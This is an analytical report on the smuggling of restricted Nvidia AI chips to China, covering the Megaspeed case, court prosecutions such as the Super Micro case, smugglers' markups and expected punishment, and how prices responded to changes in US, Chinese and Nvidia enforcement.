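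The largest set of records concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that accounts for two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases. Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, and its Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Most of these products came from the US branch of a Chinese company that the US government had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military.

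Thairath reports that Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to estimate that Megaspeed had imported around 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. That is about $33,800 a chip, a plausible legal price for a mix in which more than half were Blackwells.

About 86,000 of the chips turned up in data centres, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. If those 50,000 were all B200s, they would provide about 115,000 H100e, close to the 111,000 that Epoch AI used. At most 68,000 of the imports were older chips, so the 86,000 must include at least 18,000 Blackwells. But Nvidia employees who visited the sites saw only a few thousand Blackwells, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Either the visits missed many of them or the 86,000 figure comes from a different count.

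The missing chips may not be in China. A server that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and then moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' customs records, and Bloomberg's total would then count it twice. Other servers could have been in storage or awaiting installation. Nvidia says it has since found nearly all of the chips, which weakens the case for large-scale diversion, but a published list of serial numbers and locations would be much stronger evidence.

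Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows export control laws. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to take a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

There is strong evidence that Megaspeed had a real rental business. Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025. Many were with a Singapore unit of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, for Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028 (The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026)). *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the Alibaba unit's deposits at $3.6 billion. The $13.3 billion total combines contracts, deposits and loans, and includes about $300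 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it does not measure chip purchases.

A customer of that size could explain why Megaspeed bought so many chips, even if none went to China. The New York Times noted that serving Chinese customers remotely is not necessarily illegal but can be if a company is acting on behalf of a Chinese one. A large rental business would give a company diverting chips a convincing reason to order in bulk, so Alibaba's deposits do not show where every chip went.

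The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). US and Singaporean officials inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive, who left in August. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

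Nvidia's decision did not stop deliveries to Megaspeed. Another batch of Blackwells arrived around November 2025, and the company's Indonesian subsidiary was still importing Nvidia hardware in 2026. Some of these shipments may have been earlier orders, and others may have come from server makers or distributors that already had the chips. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported in April that Bridge Data Centres, Megaspeed's landlord at a Malaysian site, had replaced it with another cloud company.

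On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). One of the other six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba unit in the Reuters records.

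Singapore's police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they issued a warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information about the executive's role in the company. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, and its prime minister said on 24 November that the question was whether the company had broken Singaporean law. Neither Singapore nor the United States had announced charges against the company by then.

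### Servers in Chinese loan filings

Malaysian import records cannot show that a chip reached China, but filings in the Chinese central bank's registry of financed equipment can be strong but not conclusive evidence that it did. Reuters found servers listed in the registry but could not establish which chips were in them.

A New York Times investigation in December 2026, carried by The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China* (2026), identified nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. The companies had ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive or the executive's family. Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwells. The filings did not mention Nvidia and gave only the serial numbers of "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", so reporters looked up those numbers on the websites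 of the manufacturers, Super Micro and Gigabyte.

At eight chips each, 400 servers would hold about 3,200 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025. These servers probably overlap with the ones Reuters found, so adding the two counts would overstate the total. Both counts leave out servers bought by companies that paid in cash or borrowed without registering their equipment.

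Many of the filings predate the December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales, so any H200s they list had almost certainly arrived without permission. Exporting the Blackwells would be illegal regardless of the date.

A borrower could in principle pledge a server that was somewhere else, or copy a serial number from another machine. Gigabyte's records make that less likely in at least one case. Bloomberg had reported that documents placed a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to a sale to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte said it did not know how the system had reached China. It requires buyers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and it believed it had later made smaller shipments to the same customer.

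This is the clearest record of one system moving from a Malaysian buyer to Shanghai. Gigabyte did not name the buyer and would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Super Micro said it had not done business with the Chinese companies in the filings. The serial numbers show where the servers started and ended up, but not who moved them or what anyone paid.

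## What court cases show about profits and risks

Court papers give some details that serial numbers don't, such as who ordered the servers, which middlemen connected the seller to the Chinese customer, and occasionally how much someone made. They also show how long smugglers operate before anyone charges them. By December 2026, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan had brought cases involving about $3.5 billion in restricted accelerators. Most of those cases have not reached a verdict, so much of the evidence below consists of allegations.

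### The main cases

| Case | Chips | Value | Alleged period | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 H100s | About $40 million at $25,000 each | October 2022 to July 2025 | Shipping and payment records | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s shipped; 50 H200s and 10 H100 systems stopped | – | October 2024 to January 2025 for the A100s | – | Four people charged |
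| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas and New York | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million | October 2024 to May 2025 | Information about goods in a warehouse | One person and one company pleaded guilty, October 2025; two more people charged |
| Super Micro | H100s, H200s and B200s | $2.5 billion bought; $510 million expressly alleged to have gone to China | October 2023 to 2025 | Company audits and a US inspection came before the charges | One guilty plea; one trial due in March 2027; one defendant yet to appear |
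| The $170 million order | 600 servers with restricted chips | $170 million | October 2023 to early 2024 | Checks by the seller and the chipmaker | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | A100s, H100s and gaming cards | Over $300 million | 2023 to 2024 | Shipping and payment records | Owner arrested, October 2026 |
| Singapore fraud case | About 15,600 H100s | $390 million | – | – | Fraud charges |
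| Taiwan server case | 130 B300 servers, 56 of them seized | $52–72 million at US prices | From February 2025 | – | Eight people indicted, August 2026 |

The dollar values in court cases measure different things. Houston-area businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. But Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts only 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox 2025), a Commerce Department agent's affidavit, describes a Houston company, apparently Hao Global, that bought at least $60 million of chips from one US supplier. If those were the 1,776 chips, they cost about $33,800 each, which is plausible, and chips worth little more than a third of the $160 million reached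 China.

Singapore's $390 million appears to match two entries in Epoch AI's list, one for $140 million and one for $250 million. Both come to exactly $25,000 a chip, so Epoch AI probably calculated the number of chips from the dollar value.

Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, faces three counts, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), and up to 20 years in prison, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026). The accounts of what was exported and when don't quite fit together. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the exports to 2023 and 2024, but *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) lists RTX 5090s among the chips, and that card went on sale only in 2025.

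### How insiders allegedly got past Super Micro's checks

The Super Micro case is by far the largest. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, the alleged leader and a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to this buyer, which had them repackaged and sent to China.

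Super Micro's compliance team noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the defendants dealt with each check.

| Check | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| Identity of the end user | False records named the Southeast Asian company |
| Holds on shipments | Liaw and Chang worked to have them lifted |
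| Enough data-centre space | False leases suggested that the buyer had it |
| Company audits | Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor, and the group displayed thousands of non-working replicas |
| US government inspection | Sun helped set up replicas and made false statements to the officer |

An outsider could have forged the end-user records and perhaps the leases, but getting a hold lifted or influencing the choice of auditor requires someone inside the company. If the compliance team objects, that person has to be senior. Liaw ranked above most of the people whose job was to stop such a sale.

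An earlier internal review also missed the alleged scheme. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a 2024 review examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of attempts to evade the controls. By the prosecutors' dates, the scheme was already running. Even if a tenth of all orders were diverted, a random sample of 11 would include none of them 31% of the time (0.9^11), and an auditor who picked a diverted order might still have accepted the replicas as genuine.

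The prosecutors' figure of $510 million covers only late April to mid-May 2025. At about $320,000 each, that would buy some 1,600 B200 servers, which fits the Financial Times's report of large quantities reaching China in mid-May. Epoch AI also quotes a passage from the indictment alleging that "most" of the servers the company ordered went to China, which would be at least $1.25 billion worth.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not settle what Liaw knew or did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chang has not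 appeared in court. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, so Sun could testify against Liaw first if the plea deal requires it.

Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive described the company as a victim. In August 2026, the company announced that a second internal investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. It also said it had disciplined or dismissed staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies.

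Taiwanese prosecutors describe a smaller case that worked in much the same way. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a local company got onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers and ordered 130 B300 servers. Orders of more than eight required a site inspection, and the data centre meant to house the servers lacked the electricity and bandwidth for them. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly told Nvidia that the verification was complete. Two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch and the head of one of its distributors were also charged. The main charges are breach of trust and forgery rather than export-law violations.

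### An order without an insider

Three people from outside the industry who tried to buy servers didn't get nearly as far. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, in the name of a company in Thailand. English allegedly certified that none of the servers were going to China, and later paid over $20 million towards the order.

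In January 2024, English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about the coming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the thread. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai customer, and the sale fell through. A second order for 500 servers, in the name of another Thai company, also failed.

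These checks were ordinary, but this time no insider could override them. That fits the earlier argument that smugglers with an approved buyer can earn a scarcity rent.

The seller had doubts about the refused order in January 2024, but agents did not arrest Zheng until March 2026, more than two years later. During that time the group was free to try other suppliers.

### How long smugglers operate

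Most of the other US cases took about as long.

| Case | First alleged export or order | Charges | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 months |
| Earthmade | 2023 | October 2026 | 33–45 months |
| Super Micro | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| The $170 million order | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |

Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators reconstructed such cases from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards, when the chips could no longer be recovered.

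Operation Gatekeeper moved faster because agents found the goods while they were still in the United States. In May 2025, seven months after the first purchases attributed to the Houston company, investigators heard about pallets of Nvidia products in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent watched workers there disguise the products, and the government removed them. The people expecting the shipment thought the undercover agent had stolen it and wired $1 million to get it back. Agents then formally detained the goods, which included 91 eight-chip H200 boards and were worth about $30.3 million.

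This kind of seizure seems to be rare. The New Jersey goods, the 56 servers seized in Taiwan and the shipments stopped in the Janford case were worth roughly $60 million, or less than 2% of the $3.5 billion in all these cases. Even if only half of the rest reached China, the interception rate was about 3%. The true rate could be lower still, because the cases are not a random sample and a seizure can itself expose a case. An estimate of 3% is well below the ceiling of a third implied by a premium of 1.5.

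Losing a shipment is expensive for smugglers. At the January 2026 markup of $110,000 on an H200 server, a ring would have to deliver about 275 servers to make up for losing $30.3 million of goods.

### What participants earned

Epoch AI lists both a purchase cost and a resale price for two resale deals. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors have given a figure for the proceeds of one organiser, who is still at large.

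| Deal | Cost | Resale price | Gross gain | Gain per eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 H100s | $180 million | $230 million | $50 million (28%) | $83,000 |
| 2,000 H100s | About $50 million | $103 million | $53 million (106%) | $212,000 |
| 74 B300 servers | – | – | Over $21.2 million | $286,000 |

The second deal was probably less profitable than it looks. Its cost figure apparently uses Epoch AI's usual $25,000 for a bare chip, while the chips in the first deal cost $37,500 each. At $37,500 a chip, the gain on the second deal falls to $28 million, or $112,000 a server. Freight, bribes, interest and fees have to come out of these amounts.

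The $21.2 million in the Taiwanese case works out to $286,000 per server. This must be profit rather than total sales, because no one would sell a B300 server for $286,000 when it costs at least $400,000 in the United States. A profit of $286,000 per server is more than the late-2025 markup of $86,000 to $186,000 but less than the April 2026 markup of $475,000. So either some of the sales took place after prices began to rise, or the organiser bought the servers unusually cheaply.

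The 56 servers that the authorities seized would have cost $22 million to $31 million at US prices, more than the organiser is said to have made on the other 74. If the group had already paid for them, it lost money on the whole order.

There is little evidence about how sellers along the chain split the markup, but most of the markup seems to go to whoever controls the supply. In the first H100 deal, the dealer paid $300,000 for every eight chips and received $383,000. Gray-market H100 servers were selling for around $400,000 at the time, so later resellers could have added only about $17,000 between them. The $300,000 the dealer paid may have included a profit for a front company, since estimates of the legal price start at $200,000.

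Workers who repackage the goods are paid very little. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), another affidavit from Operation Gatekeeper, describes a crew that Fanyue Gong allegedly hired and paid in cash or by cheque. The crew disguised 60 eight-chip boards in about a day. If the whole crew earned $1,000 for that day, labour cost about $17 a board.

Insiders' pay is harder to establish. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors say false invoices drained about NT$39 million (roughly $1.3 million) from the distributor and hid where the proceeds went. If all of that was pay for insiders, they received about $17,000 per server delivered. In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department cites sales and revenue as the motive but gives no figure for commissions.

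A sales executive can gain from smuggling without receiving any of the Chinese markup. An extra $2.5 billion of orders at normal prices could bring bonuses, a promotion or a higher share price. Such insiders would have a reason to help divert servers even if the premium were close to 1.

Customers in China also appear to have financed much of the trade. Hao Global received over $50 million in transfers from China, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. That is close to the amount it spent with its US supplier, which was at least $60 million. Both figures are minimums, so the difference between them can't be used to calculate profit. A front company that buys with its customer's money needs little capital, and the customer probably bears much of the loss if agents seize the goods. Such a company might accept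 a small fee and leave most of the markup to others.

Kelly claimed higher rewards in a draft message quoted by prosecutors, which promised "millions of dollars in profits per order". On a $170 million order, a profit of $5 million would be only about 3%. But the message was a pitch to potential partners, and neither of the orders described in the complaint went through.

### Expected punishment per server

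The earlier example of a smuggler's costs assumed an expected punishment of $50,000 per server. The court cases make it possible to replace that with a rough estimate:

expected punishment per server = chance of conviction × people convicted × years in prison each × money value of a year / servers delivered

Every input is uncertain. The table assumes that three people go to prison and that each would have wanted $1 million for every year there. For the chance of conviction, it uses Epoch AI's detection rates of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. These rates overstate the chance of conviction, because the authorities can't reach some of the people they detect.

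The server counts come from two of the cases. The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global plea would fill 222 servers, and the roughly 80,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to the Super Micro case would fill 10,000. The maximum prison term is 10 years for Hsu and 20 for the most serious charge against Liaw. Very few sentences for smuggling AI chips are on record, so three years represents a more lenient outcome.

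| Operation and sentence | 10% chance | 25% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 servers, 3 years each | $4,000 | $10,000 | $32,000 |
| 222 servers, 10 years each | $14,000 | $34,000 | $108,000 |
| 10,000 servers, 3 years each | $90 | $225 | $720 |
| 10,000 servers, 20 years each | $600 | $1,500 | $4,800 |

Because prison terms have a legal maximum, the expected punishment per server shrinks as a smuggling operation grows. Once a ring has delivered enough servers to face the maximum sentence, delivering another thousand adds little to its expected punishment. Larger operations may be more likely to get caught, but even with an 80% chance of being caught, a large ring's expected punishment per server is tiny.

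Delay reduces the deterrent further. Sun's sentencing will come almost four years after the scheme began. Someone who discounts the future at 20% a year would treat a penalty three years away as 58% of its full size. A slow investigation also gives the ring more time to deliver servers, which lowers the punishment per server.

In July 2025 the markup on a B200 server was about $160,000. An interception rate of 3% would add about $10,000 to a smuggler's costs. Subtracting that and the 25% figures for maximum sentences leaves between $115,000 and $150,000 for handling, fines and profit. The risks of prison and seizure therefore explain only a modest part of the markup, unless smugglers greatly overestimated them.

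By early December 2026 the markup on a B300 server was around $2.7 million. At that level, the gross markup on 11 servers would match the assumed cost of three ten-year sentences, compared with 188 at the July 2025 markup. For prison to account for the whole $2.7 million, three people would have to be certain to get 20 years each after delivering only 22 servers, so fear of prison can't plausibly explain most of the markup. Seizures could explain more of it, but only if the interception rate had risen far above 3%.

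Fines could matter more than prison for a large operation, because they can grow with the amount smuggled. Hao Global could be fined up to twice its gross gain. For a smuggler who cares only about average profit, the risk of a fine that size cancels the gain if the chance of conviction is at least 50%, however high the markup. At a 25% chance, it cancels half the gain. This assumes the court can collect the fine, but a front company may have no assets left by the time it is convicted.

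The estimates for a small ring could easily be wrong by a factor of five. If each person would want $5 million instead of $1 million to accept a year in prison, the small ring's expected punishment, at a 25% chance of ten years each, rises from $34,000 to $169,000, more than the whole July 2025 markup. The large ring's rises from $1,500 to $7,500, which is still minor. So the conclusion that prison adds little to the price is much safer for rings as large as the one alleged in the Super Micro case than for rings the size of Hao Global.

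### The agency's resources

BIS investigates most of these cases, often with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million to combat illicit technology exports. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the export-control workforce, implying about 540 positions before the increase. There are also two conflicting figures for the agency's enforcement funding, $55 million and $122 million, and neither the $44 million increase nor the 2027 request shows which is right.

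Epoch AI's central estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, enough to fill 35,000 eight-chip servers. At a markup of $160,000 per server, smugglers and dealers would have shared $5.6 billion, about 12 times the entire budget requested for BIS. BIS also has to process licence applications and police exports of many other goods, including parts for Russian weapons.

In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent to China. About four-fifths came from settlements with two established US companies, neither of which had smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary, and Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay $95 million over chip-design technology. Penalties this large do much less to deter a shell company in a third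 country.

### Who ends up in court

US court cases mostly involve people whom US agents can arrest and goods that leave records in the United States. The four defendants in the Janford case all lived in the country, according to MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a notice from a Maryland intelligence-sharing centre. The Operation Gatekeeper goods passed through warehouses around New York. If a factory in Taiwan or Malaysia builds a server and a local reseller sends it to China, the server may never appear in US customs records or come within reach of US police.

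Careless smugglers are also easier to catch. Kelly's draft message called China a "banned country", and Zheng told Kelly to remove the references to China. When Kelly replied that others had already heard the same details, Zheng wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence[] against us". Prosecutors have since quoted the exchange. A group that involved no Americans, wrote nothing down and bought in small amounts would have left far less evidence.

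Large operations are harder to hide, which partly offsets this bias. The Super Micro defendants allegedly took elaborate precautions, but buying $2.5 billion of servers attracted attention anyway. The least visible smugglers are therefore probably small and medium-sized operations in Asia, along with any large ones that avoid American companies and staff.

The table therefore probably overstates the typical smuggler's expected punishment. Someone who lives in Shenzhen and never travels to a country that would extradite them to the United States has little reason to fear an American prison. That makes compensation for risk an even smaller part of the markup. American prosecutions may still raise the price by closing smuggling channels, if they frighten off the distributors and sales managers who can get an order approved.

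## What happened when enforcement changed

Comparing prices and supply before and after a change in the rules, or in how strictly officials apply them, can show how enforcement affects smuggling. Economists call this a natural experiment. It works well only if nothing else changes at the same time, and something else did in each of the four episodes below. The episodes are still useful together because an explanation that fits one may not fit another.

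### The H20 ban, April to July 2025

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China, and in July it promised to allow them again. Over those three months, smugglers brought at least $1 billion of B200s and other banned Nvidia chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed by BNN Bloomberg (2025). In May, distributors began selling the B200s to firms that supply data centres serving Chinese AI groups, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025).

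Companies that could no longer buy H20s probably turned to smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* supports this, reporting that demand for the B200 soared after the ban and that the market quietened once Nvidia announced that H20 licences were coming. But the alleged $1 billion in smuggled chips is less than a quarter of what Nvidia earned from H20s in early 2025, so smuggled B200s replaced only part of the lost supply.

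The price doesn't fit this explanation well. B200 servers got cheaper between May and July, which suggests supply was growing faster than demand. Much of that supply was probably on order before the ban. At a premium of 1.5, the $510 million of servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China by mid-May would have sold for about $765 million, or three-quarters of the newspaper's total. Nobody could have ordered, built and shipped that many in the few weeks after 9 April.

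Buyers also wanted the B200 because it was new and much faster than anything Chinese companies could buy legally, whether or not that included the H20. Some were rushing to order before the United States tightened its rules on Southeast Asia, the Financial Times (2025) reported.

The months after July are a better test. Legal H20s hardly came back, yet B300 servers sold at the end of 2025 for only about 1.2 to 1.5 times the US price, which suggests that losing the H20s was not enough to cause a high premium. The ban probably sent customers to the gray market, but smugglers could supply them without charging much more because their routes through Southeast Asia were open.

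### China's hold on H200s, from January 2026

In the same week that BIS published its rule allowing H200 sales, Chinese customs told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country, and officials warned technology companies against buying them, according to Catenaa's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 Supplier Shipments Halting Output* (2026). Nvidia had expected more than 1 million orders from Chinese customers. Makers of circuit boards and other H200 parts stopped production, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026).

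The withheld supply was large compared with smuggling. Liang and Hsiao write in *H200 exports to China point to controlled easing in US semiconductor policy* that Nvidia had planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February. That is one or two months of smuggling at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025. By Epoch AI's central estimate, a million H200s would have provided more computing power than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

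On 24 February, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). In early March, Nvidia reportedly moved H200 production capacity to its next generation of chips, after building about 250,000 H200s (IBS Electronics' *Nvidia Halts H200 Production for China*).

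Beijing's hold on H200s, often listed among the causes of the 2026 price rise, took away a supply that Chinese companies had only hoped for. They had no legal H200s in late 2025 either, when a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan. The hold can therefore explain why the price did not fall in 2026, but it probably could not have raised the price to 7 million yuan by April on its own.

It may have contributed in two ways. Companies that had put off purchases in December, expecting legal H200s, may all have gone to the gray market at once. Customs officers looking for H200s may also have stopped some smuggled servers, a risk smugglers had rarely faced on the Chinese side.

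Legal imports stayed small for the rest of the year. The US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but most never shipped, according to a congressional document described by TechSpot. This is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, unless many of those received licences after May. On either account, few of the approved chips reached the mainland. Because China needed more computing power and could legally import few Nvidia chips, any fall in smuggling would have raised the price more than in 2024, when companies could still buy H20s.

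### The US crackdown, from March 2026

The US tightened enforcement at the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, before the Super Micro charges of March 2026 with which accounts of the crackdown usually start. After the charges, Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations, and traders were losing the routes they had used for re-export. On 31 May BIS reminded exporters of its existing licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, which suggested stricter enforcement to come (BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026)).

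Nvidia's own measures may have mattered more. In July the Financial Times reported that the company had drawn up a "white list" of Asian buyers that passed tougher checks. According to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, more than half of its previous customers in the region failed the first review and lost their authorisation, though they could reapply. Many were "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia sent out inspectors and called customers to check that their business was genuine.

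The white list affected the buyers that Nvidia will supply, which smugglers find harder to replace than anything else. But the report counts customers rather than chips. If the rejected companies were mostly small, Nvidia could have removed half of its buyers and lost only a few per cent of its sales.

By June the B300 price had doubled from its late-2025 level. The table uses reported prices to show how fast it rose in each part of the following year. The April figure in brackets is the rate of increase if Caijing's lowest price of 5.5 million yuan is right rather than Reuters's 7 million.

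| Period | Average monthly rise in the B300 price | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to April 2026 | 15% (8%) | China holds H200s; Super Micro charges |
| April to June | 7% (21%) | Investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia; BIS guidance |
| June to September | 23% | Nvidia's white list; reports of new US limits |
| September to 9 November | 13% | Nvidia limits its customers' Chinese business |
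| 9 November to early December | 18% | US rule on Southeast Asia and remote access |

If Reuters's April figure is right, the price rose faster before the crackdown could have had much effect than in the two months afterwards, but if Caijing's is right, it rose more slowly. The prices are too rough to show that the March charges caused the rise, although several traders blamed the crackdown.

Prices rose fastest in the summer, which is consistent with the white list having pushed them up. Speculation could also explain the rise, since Caijing describes middlemen entering the trade in large numbers in August. Some buyers may also have been stocking up, because by the end of that month Washington was considering limits on the use of chips in overseas data centres (Wang, 2026, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*).

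Higher memory costs explain little of the early rise. Between late 2025 and April, the US price Reuters reported for a B300 server rose by $50,000, while the Chinese price rose by about $440,000.

Demand is a stronger rival explanation. The price of A100 servers already in China tripled, even though selling them required no further smuggling. Buyers must have valued them more, either because they had more work for them or because they could not get anything better. Huawei's new Ascend 950PR chip was not yet a substitute because output was limited and its software was well behind Nvidia's, Tom's Hardware reported.

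A fall in supply would produce the same increase in A100 prices. The case that supply fell therefore depends mostly on what traders and officials said about routes closing, and much less on prices. Some smuggling continued. Fortune (2026) reported in May that it had not stopped, and Malaysian customs seized servers in June and again in October.

The C4ADS (2026) search of Chinese university purchases ended in January 2026, shortly before the charges. Repeating it for later months would be an inexpensive way to check whether purchases of restricted chips fell. A drop could also mean that the universities had stopped publishing the details, so it would be stronger evidence of a real decline if purchases of unrestricted chips continued to appear.

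### The November 2026 rule

The last episode began around the start of November, when Nvidia told cloud providers that at least 51% of their services should go to customers outside China. *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes this as spoken guidance for new contracts and reports that it was unclear whether it was mandatory. "It will definitely hurt business," said one provider quoted in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

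The US government then extended its controls with a rule of 19 November, which restricted chip shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. The rule also restricted the supply of chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

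"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s or 217 B300s. The B300s would fill about 27 servers and cost about $15 million at the US price. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its Chinese customers between linked sites.

Suppliers and lenders reacted cautiously. Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other partners it would temporarily stop server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to an industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Some chip sellers refused to supply any cloud company that rented even part of its capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting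 to Chinese firms* (2026). Lenders delayed a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese customers.

Prices then moved in opposite directions inside and outside China. Outside China, sellers offered thousands of B300s, and the hourly rent for one fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Stan takes both figures from an index kept by Liquid Compute, a New York startup. Inside China, the quoted price of a B300 server rose from about 19 million yuan on 9 November to about 22 million in early December.

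This pattern rules out several simple explanations.

| Cause | Price outside China | Price inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Demand grows worldwide | Up | Up |
| Demand grows only in China | Up slightly or unchanged | Up |
| Manufacturers produce more chips | Down | Down |
| Smuggling gets harder | Down | Up |
| Chinese companies can no longer rent abroad | Down | Up |

If smuggling costs stayed the same and smugglers could easily expand, server prices in Malaysia and Shenzhen would tend to move together. When the gap widened, smugglers would buy more servers in Malaysia, supporting the price there, and sell more in Shenzhen, lowering the price there. If the price instead falls in Malaysia and rises in Shenzhen, and the gap stays wide, either smuggling has become more expensive and risky or the existing channels are full.

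But the last two rows of the table are identical, and the November rule made both of the changes they describe. When a Chinese company loses access to chips it rented in Johor, those chips sit idle, which lowers rents there. The company may then look for chips in China, which raises the price in Shenzhen. The price gap could widen this way even if getting a server out of Malaysia were no harder than before, as long as smugglers had no spare capacity. The gap is good evidence that it became harder for Chinese companies to use chips located abroad, but it does not show how much harder physical smuggling became.

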